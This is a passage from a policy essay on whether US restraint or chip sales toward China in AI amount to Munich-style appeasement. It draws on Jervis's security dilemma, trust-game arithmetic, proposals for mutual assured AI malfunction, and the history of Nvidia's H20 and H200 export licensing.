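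### What British leaders thought they were doing

In *Guilty Men* (1940), three journalists writing as "Cato" blamed Chamberlain and his colleagues for Britain's plight. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, counts this best-seller among the most cited works on the subject. Its readers came to see Chamberlain as a fool or a coward, and most people still see him that way.

Historians have been less united. In *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, Evans describes revisionists such as David Dilks, who thought the policy was realistic in the circumstances. R.A.C. Parker replied that Chamberlain rearmed too cautiously, greatly overestimated German strength and clung to appeasement long after it had plainly failed. John Charmley thought Britain should have stayed out of the war and let Hitler and Stalin exhaust each other. Beiriger, reviewing two recent books on the period, finds the policy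 as controversial as ever.

The revisionists can point out that Britain's forces were spread thin. In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff warned the government that they couldn't foresee a time when Britain would be able to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and urged it to reduce the number of its enemies.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, offer a more specific defence. They distinguish three reasons for making one-sided concessions: to settle a rival's grievances, to calm a lesser enemy and concentrate on a greater one, and to gain time to rearm or find allies. They argue that British leaders mainly wanted to gain time. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and didn't expect concessions to prevent a war for good. These leaders thought the balance of power had already shifted to Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would shift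 it back by the end of the decade.

Chamberlain's early record fits this account. Treisman reports that in 1934, as chancellor, Chamberlain proposed cutting imperial defence to pay for an air force that could deter Hitler, and was even willing to stop defending the naval base at Singapore. His conduct after Munich fits it less well. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, writes that Foreign Secretary Halifax and other ministers told Chamberlain to speed up rearmament, but he refused because he believed he had brought back peace. Chamberlain may have wanted time to rearm while hoping he wouldn't need the weapons.

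### Did the delay help Britain?

Germany benefited more from the delay than Britain did. Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, accepts that Britain was trying to gain time but cites an index of military, industrial and demographic strength on which it fell further behind Germany. Between 1934 and 1939, Germany's share of the great powers' combined capabilities rose from 14% to 24%, while Britain's rose from 9.5% to 13%. Britain had grown stronger in absolute terms, but Germany had gone from about one and a half times Britain's strength to more than 1.8 times.

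Part of Germany's gain came directly from the concessions. The military historian Williamson Murray points out that the German army had only three armoured divisions in 1938, all with light tanks. It had ten when it invaded France in 1940, and three of those used Czech tanks. Czech weapons also equipped four infantry divisions. In 1938 Germany was short of oil, rubber and foreign currency, and it didn't yet have the supplies that the Soviet Union provided after their pact of August 1939.

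Defenders of the Munich agreement answer that Britain needed the extra year to build the fighters and radar that saved it in 1940. Murray replies that the German air force couldn't have mounted a serious bombing campaign from bases in Germany in 1938, and that after Munich Britain extended its existing fighter contract from two years to three without raising production. He is persuasive about the balance of forces, but less so in his confidence that Germany would have lost, because he also admits that nobody can predict what Poland and the Soviet Union would have done.

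Pischedda blames the error on competition neglect, the psychologists' term for concentrating on one's own prospects and forgetting that a competitor is improving too. British intelligence had been reporting since late 1936 that German land and air forces were growing faster than Britain and its allies could match. At a crucial cabinet meeting on 22 March 1938, a minister whom the minutes don't name conceded that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, then asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" His colleagues went back to discussing how much stronger British defences would be in two years.

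The same criticism applies to people who defend chip sales by saying that Nvidia keeps its better chips for American customers. American companies may well have excellent chips in two years, but the minister's question was about relative strength. Answering it for AI requires estimating how fast both countries would advance with and without the sales.

### From Korea to Iraq

American presidents have used Munich to justify fighting, or preparing to fight, in almost every decade since 1945. Harry Truman thought communism was acting in Korea as Hitler had acted in Europe. Lyndon Johnson told the historian Doris Kearns that if he left Vietnam, he would be "doing exactly what Chamberlain did". Before invading Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush recalled that "some chose to appease murderous dictators". In Britain, Anthony Eden, who had resigned as foreign secretary a few months before Munich, treated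 Egypt's president Nasser as a new Hitler during the Suez crisis of 1956. The historian Harold James (2022) thinks Eden was wrong about Nasser and both Presidents Bush were wrong about Saddam Hussein.

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to process information and reach decisions, as well as for rhetoric. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes how a leader uses a past case to make sense of a new one and to forecast what an action will lead to. Applied to Munich, the reasoning is that giving in to Hitler's territorial demands led to a larger war, so giving in to another dictator's demands now will lead to one too.

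The forecast is sound only if the two cases share the features that produced the result. Hitler was impossible to satisfy because he needed a general war to get what he wanted. Very few other dictators have needed one, though many have made territorial demands. Record notes that North Vietnam's ambitions were confined to the former French Indochina.

The choice of analogy can also settle the answer in advance. Khong's study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965 has chapters on Korea, the 1930s and Dien Bien Phu, where the Vietnamese communists defeated a French army in 1954. An official thinking of Munich would want to fight, while one who remembered Dien Bien Phu had good reason to stay out.

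Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, complains in the Quincy Institute's *Appeasement Is Underrated* that politicians constantly cite Munich as if one episode could explain what America should do today. When he hears it, he suspects he is being sold "a bill of goods". Fettweis (2023) would rather people forgot the conference than kept misremembering it. Their impatience is understandable, but bad uses of an analogy don't show that every use is bad. The analogy fit Iraq and North Vietnam poorly because neither could ever have dominated its continent, whereas China has the size and industry to be a threat on the scale of 1930s Germany, if it wanted to be.

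### Munich and AI compared

The comparison is weakest on the rival's aims. Hitler wanted to rule Europe, whereas China wants Taiwan and control of disputed waters, and it is unclear how much more it wants. Responsible Statecraft denies that China has any goal that would require a great-power war. That is too confident, because an attack on Taiwan could easily start one. A critic can reply that Hitler's aims also looked limited while he was taking German-speaking areas, and that a government in Powell's model can't tell in advance whether a rival's aims are limited. This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't make China resemble Nazi Germany.

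Hitler also threatened war to get what he asked for. Beijing made no such threat over the H200. It has restricted how many H200s its companies may import and has pushed them to use Chinese chips instead, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026) reported that many Chinese commentators saw the American offer as a trap that would make their country dependent. The analogy is therefore weaker for chip sales than it would be for a concession that Beijing had extracted by threatening to withhold rare earths.

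The United States leads in AI, while Britain in 1938 believed it was behind. This difference seems to weaken the comparison, since even Winston Churchill, the best-known critic of Munich, said in 1950 that appeasement from weakness was futile but that appeasement from strength "might be the surest and only path to world peace". But if Murray is right that Britain and France were stronger than they thought in 1938 and gave their advantage away, Munich is much closer to what critics of chip sales fear.

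Territory and technology differ in ways that mostly count against the analogy. Czechoslovakia's mountains and border fortifications protected the rest of the country, so giving them up was like letting an army across the river in Fearon's model. A batch of chips shifts the balance more gradually and soon falls behind newer ones. But Germany also gained technology, including the Skoda arms works, which was still producing weapons for the German army in 1945. Selling China chipmaking machines would resemble handing over Skoda more than selling it chips would. Rush Doshi, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), calls the chip exports "possibly decisive in the AI race". If he is right, the distinction between land and chips is not very reassuring.

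Nuclear weapons weaken the analogy a great deal. Germany conquered France in six weeks and then tried to bomb Britain into submission. China couldn't do anything similar to the United States without risking its own destruction, however good its AI became. Nuclear weapons protect America's allies and partners less reliably, because Beijing might doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear war for Taiwan.

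Trade probably weakens the analogy with the 1930s, but by less than Record supposed. In 2005 he thought China's dependence on American customers and Gulf oil set it apart from Hitler's Germany. But Germany depended on imports too, and this gave Hitler a reason to expand. Murray says economic difficulties helped persuade Hitler to seize the rest of Czechoslovakia, with its raw materials and foreign currency. Similarly, China's shortage of advanced chips could make Taiwan's chip factories more tempting. It could also make China more careful, since a war might destroy the factories and would end most of its trade with the West.

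At Munich, other governments gave away land that belonged to the Czechs. Nobody loses territory when Nvidia sells a chip or when two governments limit their own AI systems. A concession may still harm other people, such as Chinese citizens whose government uses AI to watch them, or Filipino sailors who face a better-equipped Chinese navy. If the United States traded away its support for Taiwan in exchange for Chinese promises on AI, the Taiwanese would be in the position of the Czechs, and the comparison with Munich would be hard to reject.

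Britain changed its policy in 1939 but could not give the Czechs back their fortifications. Washington can change course more easily. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to export H200s case by case since January 2026. It can therefore refuse the next one. This weakens the comparison for chips, pledges and limits, but not for know-how, because Washington could not recover know-how it had shared, just as Britain could not recover the Czech tanks.

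On most of these points, Munich is a poor comparison for the policies that critics attack, and it fits mutual limits even less well than sales. It fits best where a concession gives the rival a lasting means of producing power.

### Two other precedents

Some people who dislike the Munich comparison point instead to the years around 1900, when Britain made concessions to the rising United States and avoided a war. Others prefer 1914, when none of the great powers backed down and all of them suffered for it. Both comparisons should be tested with the same questions as the Munich one.

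| Feature | Britain and the United States, about 1900 | Europe in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's aims | Dominance in the Americas | Historians still dispute Germany's aims |
| Ahead or behind | Britain was stronger at sea, but America was growing faster | Germany had the best army but expected Russia to overtake it |
| What was at stake | Borders and a canal | Serbia's independence and the strength of rival alliances |
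| Nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Trade between the rivals | Heavy | Heavy |
| Third parties who paid | Canada, over the Alaskan border | Serbia and Belgium |
| Chance to reverse course | Small | Small once armies had begun to mobilise |

The American precedent resembles the present more closely than Munich does in two respects: Britain was a leading power facing a rising one, and American demands were mainly regional. Britain's concessions seem not to have encouraged further demands. Treisman quotes the *Philadelphia Press* of January 1896 on Britain's moderation over Venezuela: "No American has dreamed of attributing this to cowardice."

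But Britain and the United States shared a language and both had elected governments, which made it easier for them to trust each other. The disputed land in South America mattered much less to Britain than Taiwan matters to its 23 million inhabitants. Although Britain kept the peace, it permanently lost its position in the Western Hemisphere, and the United States later surpassed it everywhere else. An American who wants both peace and lasting primacy could accept this history and still reject accommodation.

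1914 most resembles the AI case in the incentive to act before a rival grows too strong. German generals feared that Russia's army and railways would be too strong for them by about 1917, and some preferred to fight before then. Chinese leaders might think similarly if they expected America to cross a decisive threshold in AI. People who explain 1914 with the spiral model see it as a warning against an arms race. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany deliberately sought war to expand, and on his account 1914 supports the deterrence model. The case also includes no large one-sided concession, so it can show that refusing to give way is dangerous but not that giving way would have been safe.

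### When a concession signals strength

Some economists have also defended Chamberlain. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a challenger that can make a small attack as a probe and follow it with a larger one. The defender threatens in advance to punish either attack. It can go back on the threat, but incurs a penalty if it does. An ordinary challenger attacks only if it expects to gain. Others attack whatever the defender threatens, and some of these stop after the probe because they only wanted one thing.

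Suppose the probe is worth 0.5 to an ordinary challenger and the main attack is worth 1. If the defender lets the probe pass but is certain to inflict a loss of 1.5 after a main attack, the challenger can't gain by starting. Suppose also that one challenger in five starts regardless, and that half of these stop after the probe. The defender then does better to wait, because it has to punish only 10% of all challengers, rather than the 20% it would have to punish if it answered every probe.

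In this situation, ignoring a probe is a sign of strength, because the defender's threat against the main attack is so credible that it does not need to prove its resolve by punishing the probe. If a weak defender can abandon its threat with little loss, however, challengers probe to find out whether the defender is strong or weak. A strong defender punishes the probe at once, while a weak one lets it pass and then suffers the main attack. The usual view of appeasement is correct in this second situation.

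Levine and Ohanian see Chamberlain as a leader committed to punishing a second attack who had the bad luck to face an enemy nobody could deter. The history doesn't fit this account very well. Their model requires the threat of punishment to exist before the probe, but in March 1938 Chamberlain privately wrote that he had given up any idea of guaranteeing Czechoslovakia, and he guaranteed Poland only after Hitler had taken Prague. Munich also did so much damage because it made Hitler stronger, whereas in their model a successful probe doesn't strengthen the challenger.

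The model is more useful for asking how Beijing would interpret a concession. Washington has banned chip sales to China, allowed them and shelved a rule under pressure, so its threats look easy to abandon and a concession is more likely to look weak. If Congress banned sales of the most advanced chips, a president would find it harder to give way on those, and selling older ones would look more like the choice of a country that had already decided how far it would go.

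### Promises from an unchecked government

The best defence of the Munich argument rests on the lack of domestic checks on China's leader, not on China wanting what Hitler wanted. Hitler could break his promise about Czechoslovakia so easily because he had abolished the opposition parties, controlled the press and put himself above the courts, so nobody in Germany could hold him to it. Xi doesn't answer to an elected opposition, independent courts or a free press either. If he signed a secret limit on military AI and then ignored it, no Chinese legislator would hold a hearing and no newspaper would publish the leak. Even a government with modest aims might cheat if it became frightened, or if a new leader wanted more.

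This is a strong argument against relying on assurances alone, such as a pledge not to sabotage data centres or a limit on training that outsiders can't observe. It has much less force against an agreement that each side can check. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. But the same dictatorship destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that let American inspectors watch.

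The argument also has little bearing on chip sales, in which China promises almost nothing that matters to American security. The main exception is any promise that the chips won't reach the Chinese armed forces, which American officials would have to verify for themselves.

### What one case can establish

Munich shows that concessions to a dictatorship can end in disaster, even when experienced politicians make them for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Estimating how often this happens requires counting the concessions that ended well too. Suppose someone initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one failure, they should put the chance that the next concession will fail at two in three. If they then learn that Britain's concessions to the United States succeeded, the estimate falls back to one in two.

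Munich should get less weight than a case picked at random, because people remember it for how terribly it failed and soon forget concessions that lead to decades of peace. Few Americans could say what Britain conceded over Alaska. Levine and Ohanian mention Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met almost no punishment and made no larger attack in the following 49 years, and Russia, which took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. They conclude that Turkey had limited aims and that Putin did not, but they base this on what each did next. American officials would have to judge China's aims before deciding on a concession.

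## The reply that firmness can cause the conflict it fears

Munich is a warning about giving way to a state that wants more. People who favour restraint worry about the opposite mistake of treating a frightened state as a greedy one, which could cause the conflict Washington hoped to prevent.

### How frightened states end up fighting

Most versions of this argument go back to the American political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) analysed situations in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make another less safe, though neither wants to attack. One of his examples is Britain before 1914, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping. When Germany began building one too, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring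 Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the British fleet could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

Leaders make the problem worse when they assume that a rival knows their weapons are defensive, because they then take its objections as proof of bad intentions. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. An American official who regards chip controls as purely defensive could likewise take Beijing's protests as proof of bad intentions.

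The MIT course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises Jervis's two models of how such quarrels turn into wars. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects better behaviour. Instead, the other state becomes frightened or angry, so it arms and grows more hostile. The first concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to a greedy rival, which takes them as weakness and demands more. When the first state decides to resist, its rival doesn't believe the warning and goes too far. Premise 2 of the appeasement objection describes the first half of the deterrence model.

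Spirals can occur without a misunderstanding. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, and Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, describes states that knowingly threaten others to protect themselves. Better communication between Washington and Beijing would therefore help only up to a point.

The MIT handout also lists conditions that make concessions more dangerous: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong enough to think its threats produced the concession, or the concession gives it resources that help it take more. China is strong, and compute adds to its power, so chip sales look risky on at least two of these counts. A mutual limit on AI gives China no new resources. Someone could therefore consistently apply the deterrence model to chip sales and the spiral model to mutual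 limits.

### When the security dilemma is severe

Jervis argues that two conditions make a security dilemma severe. The first is that attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. Each state then gains by striking first. The second is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so that a peaceful state can't arm without appearing aggressive. Combining the two conditions gives four situations:

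| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both states can often be safe enough |
| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning | Most stable |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most of them thought attack had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise first. Machine guns and trenches soon proved them wrong. Jervis says that if they had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

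AI seems to favour attack in cyber conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a defender has to find and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The largest data centres are also exposed, because their size and heat make them hard to bury. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the advantage may shift. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up the development of offensive capabilities.

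This is partly because AI meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in an American bank's software could also find them in a Chinese bank's. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford accept that military and civilian uses of general AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need enormous data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the ordinary economy. That distinction looks weaker now, because companies use the world's largest data centres to train and sell commercial models. Beijing can see from satellite images how big a site is, but not what its owners are trying to build there.

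Nuclear weapons make the situation less dangerous. No country can defend itself against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that secure nuclear forces have much the same effect as strong defences. Both sides can have such forces at once, and neither gains by striking first. This protection depends on each side's confidence that its missiles would survive an attack.

Jervis suggested that a country could show it accepted this arrangement by giving up research on hunting the other side's missile submarines, though he saw that it might need such research to protect its own. The United States could similarly decide not to use AI to track China's missile submarines. This restraint would cover what worries Beijing most and transfer no technology, but China would find it very hard to check.

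### A trust game

Even two peaceful countries may race if they don't trust each other. Jervis compares their situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters all prefer a stag to a rabbit, but they can catch the stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself.

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing in AI. Each values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, mutual racing at 2 and being left behind at 0. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected values are:

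Restraint: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when p, the chance that the rival holds back, is 2/3 or more. A country that puts p at 60% will race, because the expected payoff is 2.6 for racing and 2.4 for restraint. It will do so even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back and it would prefer that neither raced. The rival then sees it racing and has more reason to race too.

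A safeguard can reduce how much trust each side needs. If it raises the value of being left behind from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 1 + 3p, and the required chance that the other side will also hold back falls to 1/2. Jervis explains that a state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. He cites American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead. The programme's supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

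America's lead in compute is a safeguard of this kind. If China broke an agreement, American companies could start again with far more chips, so selling China enough chips to close much of the gap would make restraint riskier for Washington. But the lead also makes China's worst outcome worse. If being left behind is worth −2 to China, it needs to put the chance of American restraint at 4/5 or more to restrain itself. If Washington kept its lead and also wanted Chinese restraint, it would have to do more to reassure Beijing.

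If a state instead values racing alone at 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p whatever p is, so the state races even if it is certain that its rival won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is how hawks see China's preferences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show that Americans who recommend racing assign the same order of preferences to their own country. Reassurance can't persuade such a state to stop. It will stop only if racing alone becomes less attractive, either because others can punish it or because it learns that winning is worth less than it thought.

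### Why winning may be worth less than it seems

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. Those who want to race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If these assumptions are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and try to stop it, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres.

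Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but China could notice the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers, and Soviet spies learned a good deal even about the Manhattan Project. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the United States gains little by racing if China can steal its models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

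The second danger is that the United States would lose control of its own AI. A country would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to catch up, and methods of controlling AI are least likely to keep up when it improves that fast. The third danger is that a race meant to protect democracy from Chinese autocracy might end democracy in America, because whoever ran a system that could defeat every foreign army could also overpower Congress and the courts.

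This is a serious problem for people like Aschenbrenner, who accept the assumptions and recommend the race. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it doesn't affect people who want to keep a general technological lead without a sprint to superintelligence. The danger of war is also uncertain. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but unlike a Chinese government, the players didn't have to fear American nuclear retaliation.

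They also argue that mutual restraint doesn't require near-perfect verification. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their paper, adds that the worse a race would be, the more imperfection both sides can tolerate. In their example, a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. That state should choose restraint as long as the chance that its rival does the same is above 1/9.

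That figure depends on treating defeat as barely worse than mutual racing. If superintelligence gave the winner complete power over the loser, being left behind might be worth −100, and restraint would require about a 93% chance that the other side also held back. So the assumption that makes a race so dangerous also makes trusting the other side more dangerous.

Another of their examples illustrates the difficulty. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad. Leaving aside the danger of war, building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cared only about survival would build. An agreement would change its mind if verification brought the chance of a Chinese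 project below 10%, which is a demanding standard but well short of certainty.

### Is a promise of restraint an undue concession?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a policy under which the United States would build very powerful AI but promise not to use it to destroy other governments. To the charge that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession, they reply that the purpose is to benefit the United States. They argue that a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, so it should give up the option of overthrowing its rivals if keeping that option makes a preventive war too likely. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

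The appeal to American interests doesn't fully answer the charge. Chamberlain also thought he was serving his country's interests, and a one-sided promise still counts as appeasement in Treisman's sense. The better defence is that by making such a promise, America would give up only an option that China's nuclear weapons probably deny it anyway.

Beijing wouldn't have to believe the promise completely. It would fear for its survival only if it thought that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get one, and that Washington would use it to overthrow the Chinese government. If it gave each step an even chance, given the steps before it, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. Assurances that halved its estimate of the last step's probability would reduce the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make waiting look better than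 war.

Patell and Guest suggest several ways to support the promise, such as training American models to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more say over a first strike. They accept that no single measure would be enough, and that reassurance would be hardest if Beijing were certain America was about to gain overwhelming power. A promise would also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers saw it as an extension of American state power.

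### Restraint with continued investment

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, proposes a version of restraint that asks the United States to give up even less. He recommends that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also recommends that Washington collect better intelligence on Chinese progress, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and make American society harder to damage. He most emphasises the last measure, which includes securing power grids and networks, dispersing data centres and preparing for disasters. He argues that nuclear peace lasted because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, and that resilience would give both countries similar confidence about AI.

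In the trust game, resilience raises the value of the worst outcome. It also protects against terrorists and accidents, so the United States would benefit from it even if China turned out to be greedy.

Premise 3 has almost no force against this proposal or Patell and Guest's promise, because under both the United States transfers nothing to China and keeps building. Katzke and Futerman go further and ask both countries to forgo superintelligence, but they would still let the United States pursue a general lead in technology. None of these writers recommends surrendering the AI race, so critics who describe all restraint that way are misdescribing their proposals.

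Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single advance letting one country dominate the other. He says most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear that China will soon fall decisively behind, but he accepts that this could change if AI suddenly crossed a threshold. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, each country's fear of falling decisively behind could produce the race he hopes to prevent.

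Some kinds of resilience could also alarm China. A hardened data centre protects an attempt at dominance just as well as ordinary research, whereas better-protected hospitals threaten nobody. Similarly, many arms controllers during the Cold War opposed missile defences around cities because a country that could shelter its population might feel free to attack. Mazarr's plan would be more reassuring if it concentrated on civilian networks and allowed some outside observation of the largest training sites.

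### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* agrees that an American bid for monopoly would provoke China, but proposes to keep the peace through threats of sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce a decisive advantage or escape human control. A state might start by spying, then tamper with training data, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. If every government expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

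In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) dismiss a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. They say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They regard an attempt at total dominance as the aggressive act and the threat of sabotage as self-defence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja do allow for cooperation, but they think governments will accept inspections only if they also face a threat, so deterrence could lead to verified agreements.

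The trust game shows how this could work on a greedy state. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops a lone racer, and suppose a stopped racer gets 2 and a successful one gets 5. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 3s, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if s is above 1/3. Even a state that wanted to dominate would then have a reason to hold back, if it expected its rival to do the same.

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and neither would know when to strike. Both might end up watching each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Nuclear deterrence, by comparison, has a clear red line, Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that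 the proposal in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI carrying out AI research without human involvement is a useful red line. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also note that vague threats have helped deter cyberattacks on the American power grid. This is a fair reply about vagueness, but it doesn't explain how China would know that an American laboratory had removed the last humans from its research. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. If only one side could do both, the other would have no protection.

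Mutual assured AI malfunction also doesn't fit the label of appeasement well. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI chips from rogue actors and expanding American chip manufacturing. It argues that the United States should give up its bid for monopoly because China wouldn't allow that bid to succeed.

### If China exploits restraint

Critics of restraint can answer that a greedy China would welcome American promises, make some of its own and keep racing. Jervis recognised this danger. He thought British leaders had learned the lesson of 1914 too well and so treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, though Ripsman and Levy dispute this reading. In the trust game, restraint can't be the better choice if the chance that China will race regardless is above 1/3. The safeguard raises this threshold to 1/2. Someone who thought a greedy China and a peaceful one equally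 likely would therefore need the safeguard, and would also have to be sure that a peaceful China would hold back.

Reassurance can also be risky. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful aims without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinct and neither has the advantage. With AI, offence and defence are not distinct, and one probably has the advantage. This is a good reason to be wary of restraint that requires the United States to give up capabilities it might need for defence. It is a much weaker reason not to promise to leave the Chinese government in place, though Beijing would also find such a promise easier to doubt.

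Verification might fail too. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres could require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. Governments may refuse inspections thorough enough to catch cheating, because inspectors could learn military secrets. Partial verification still has some value. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching China in time for the United States to race as well, the expected value of being cheated rises from 0 to 1, which is the safeguard in the game. With a 90% chance of catching it, restraint is worthwhile even if China has only a 1/6 chance of complying. These figures assume that falling behind is bad but bearable. If it would be a catastrophe, a 10% chance of missing the cheating is far too high.

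The last rejoinder is that China will race whatever Washington does. If that were certain, one-sided restraint in development would be a mistake, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might then be warranted. But they doubt that it is certain and argue that American behaviour affects what China does. China's emphasis on applications gives this doubt some support, though a shortage of chips might explain that emphasis.

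People who think a race is inevitable sometimes don't consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did. He recommended building. Writers who consider only whether America or China should win the AI race also leave out the possibility that neither races.

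To guard against misjudging China, Washington could offer a limit that would lapse if inspectors found a violation, keep its chips and engineers ready to resume work, and begin with small steps that would do little harm if Beijing cheated. Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps because each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Dividing it would be least useful if AI advanced so fast that the first violation decided the outcome.

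## What happened when the United States allowed chip sales

The US government has already tried something like Jervis's small steps, though not for his reasons. It banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again three months later and then approved a stronger chip. Critics feared that China would use the chips to catch up, while supporters hoped that Chinese companies would come to depend on American technology. The Chinese government let its companies buy very few of the chips.

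### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia has been unable to sell China its leading AI chips since 2022, according to Fortune (2025). It designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export rules. On 9 April 2025 the American government told the company that the H20 would need a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter, and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

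The ban lasted about three months. Fortune (2025) reported that the government began to license H20 sales to approved Chinese buyers in July, and that the administration announced plans in August to take 15% of the proceeds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology by selling them weaker chips, and to keep the best ones for America (quoted in Croucher, 2026, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*).

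Chinese regulators, reportedly insulted by the remark, then pressed technology companies to stop ordering the H20. China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain suspected security flaws in the chip. A month later some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia hadn't shipped any H20s under them, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). VectorShift records in its summary of the call that Nvidia still hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in the next quarter if the political problems eased.

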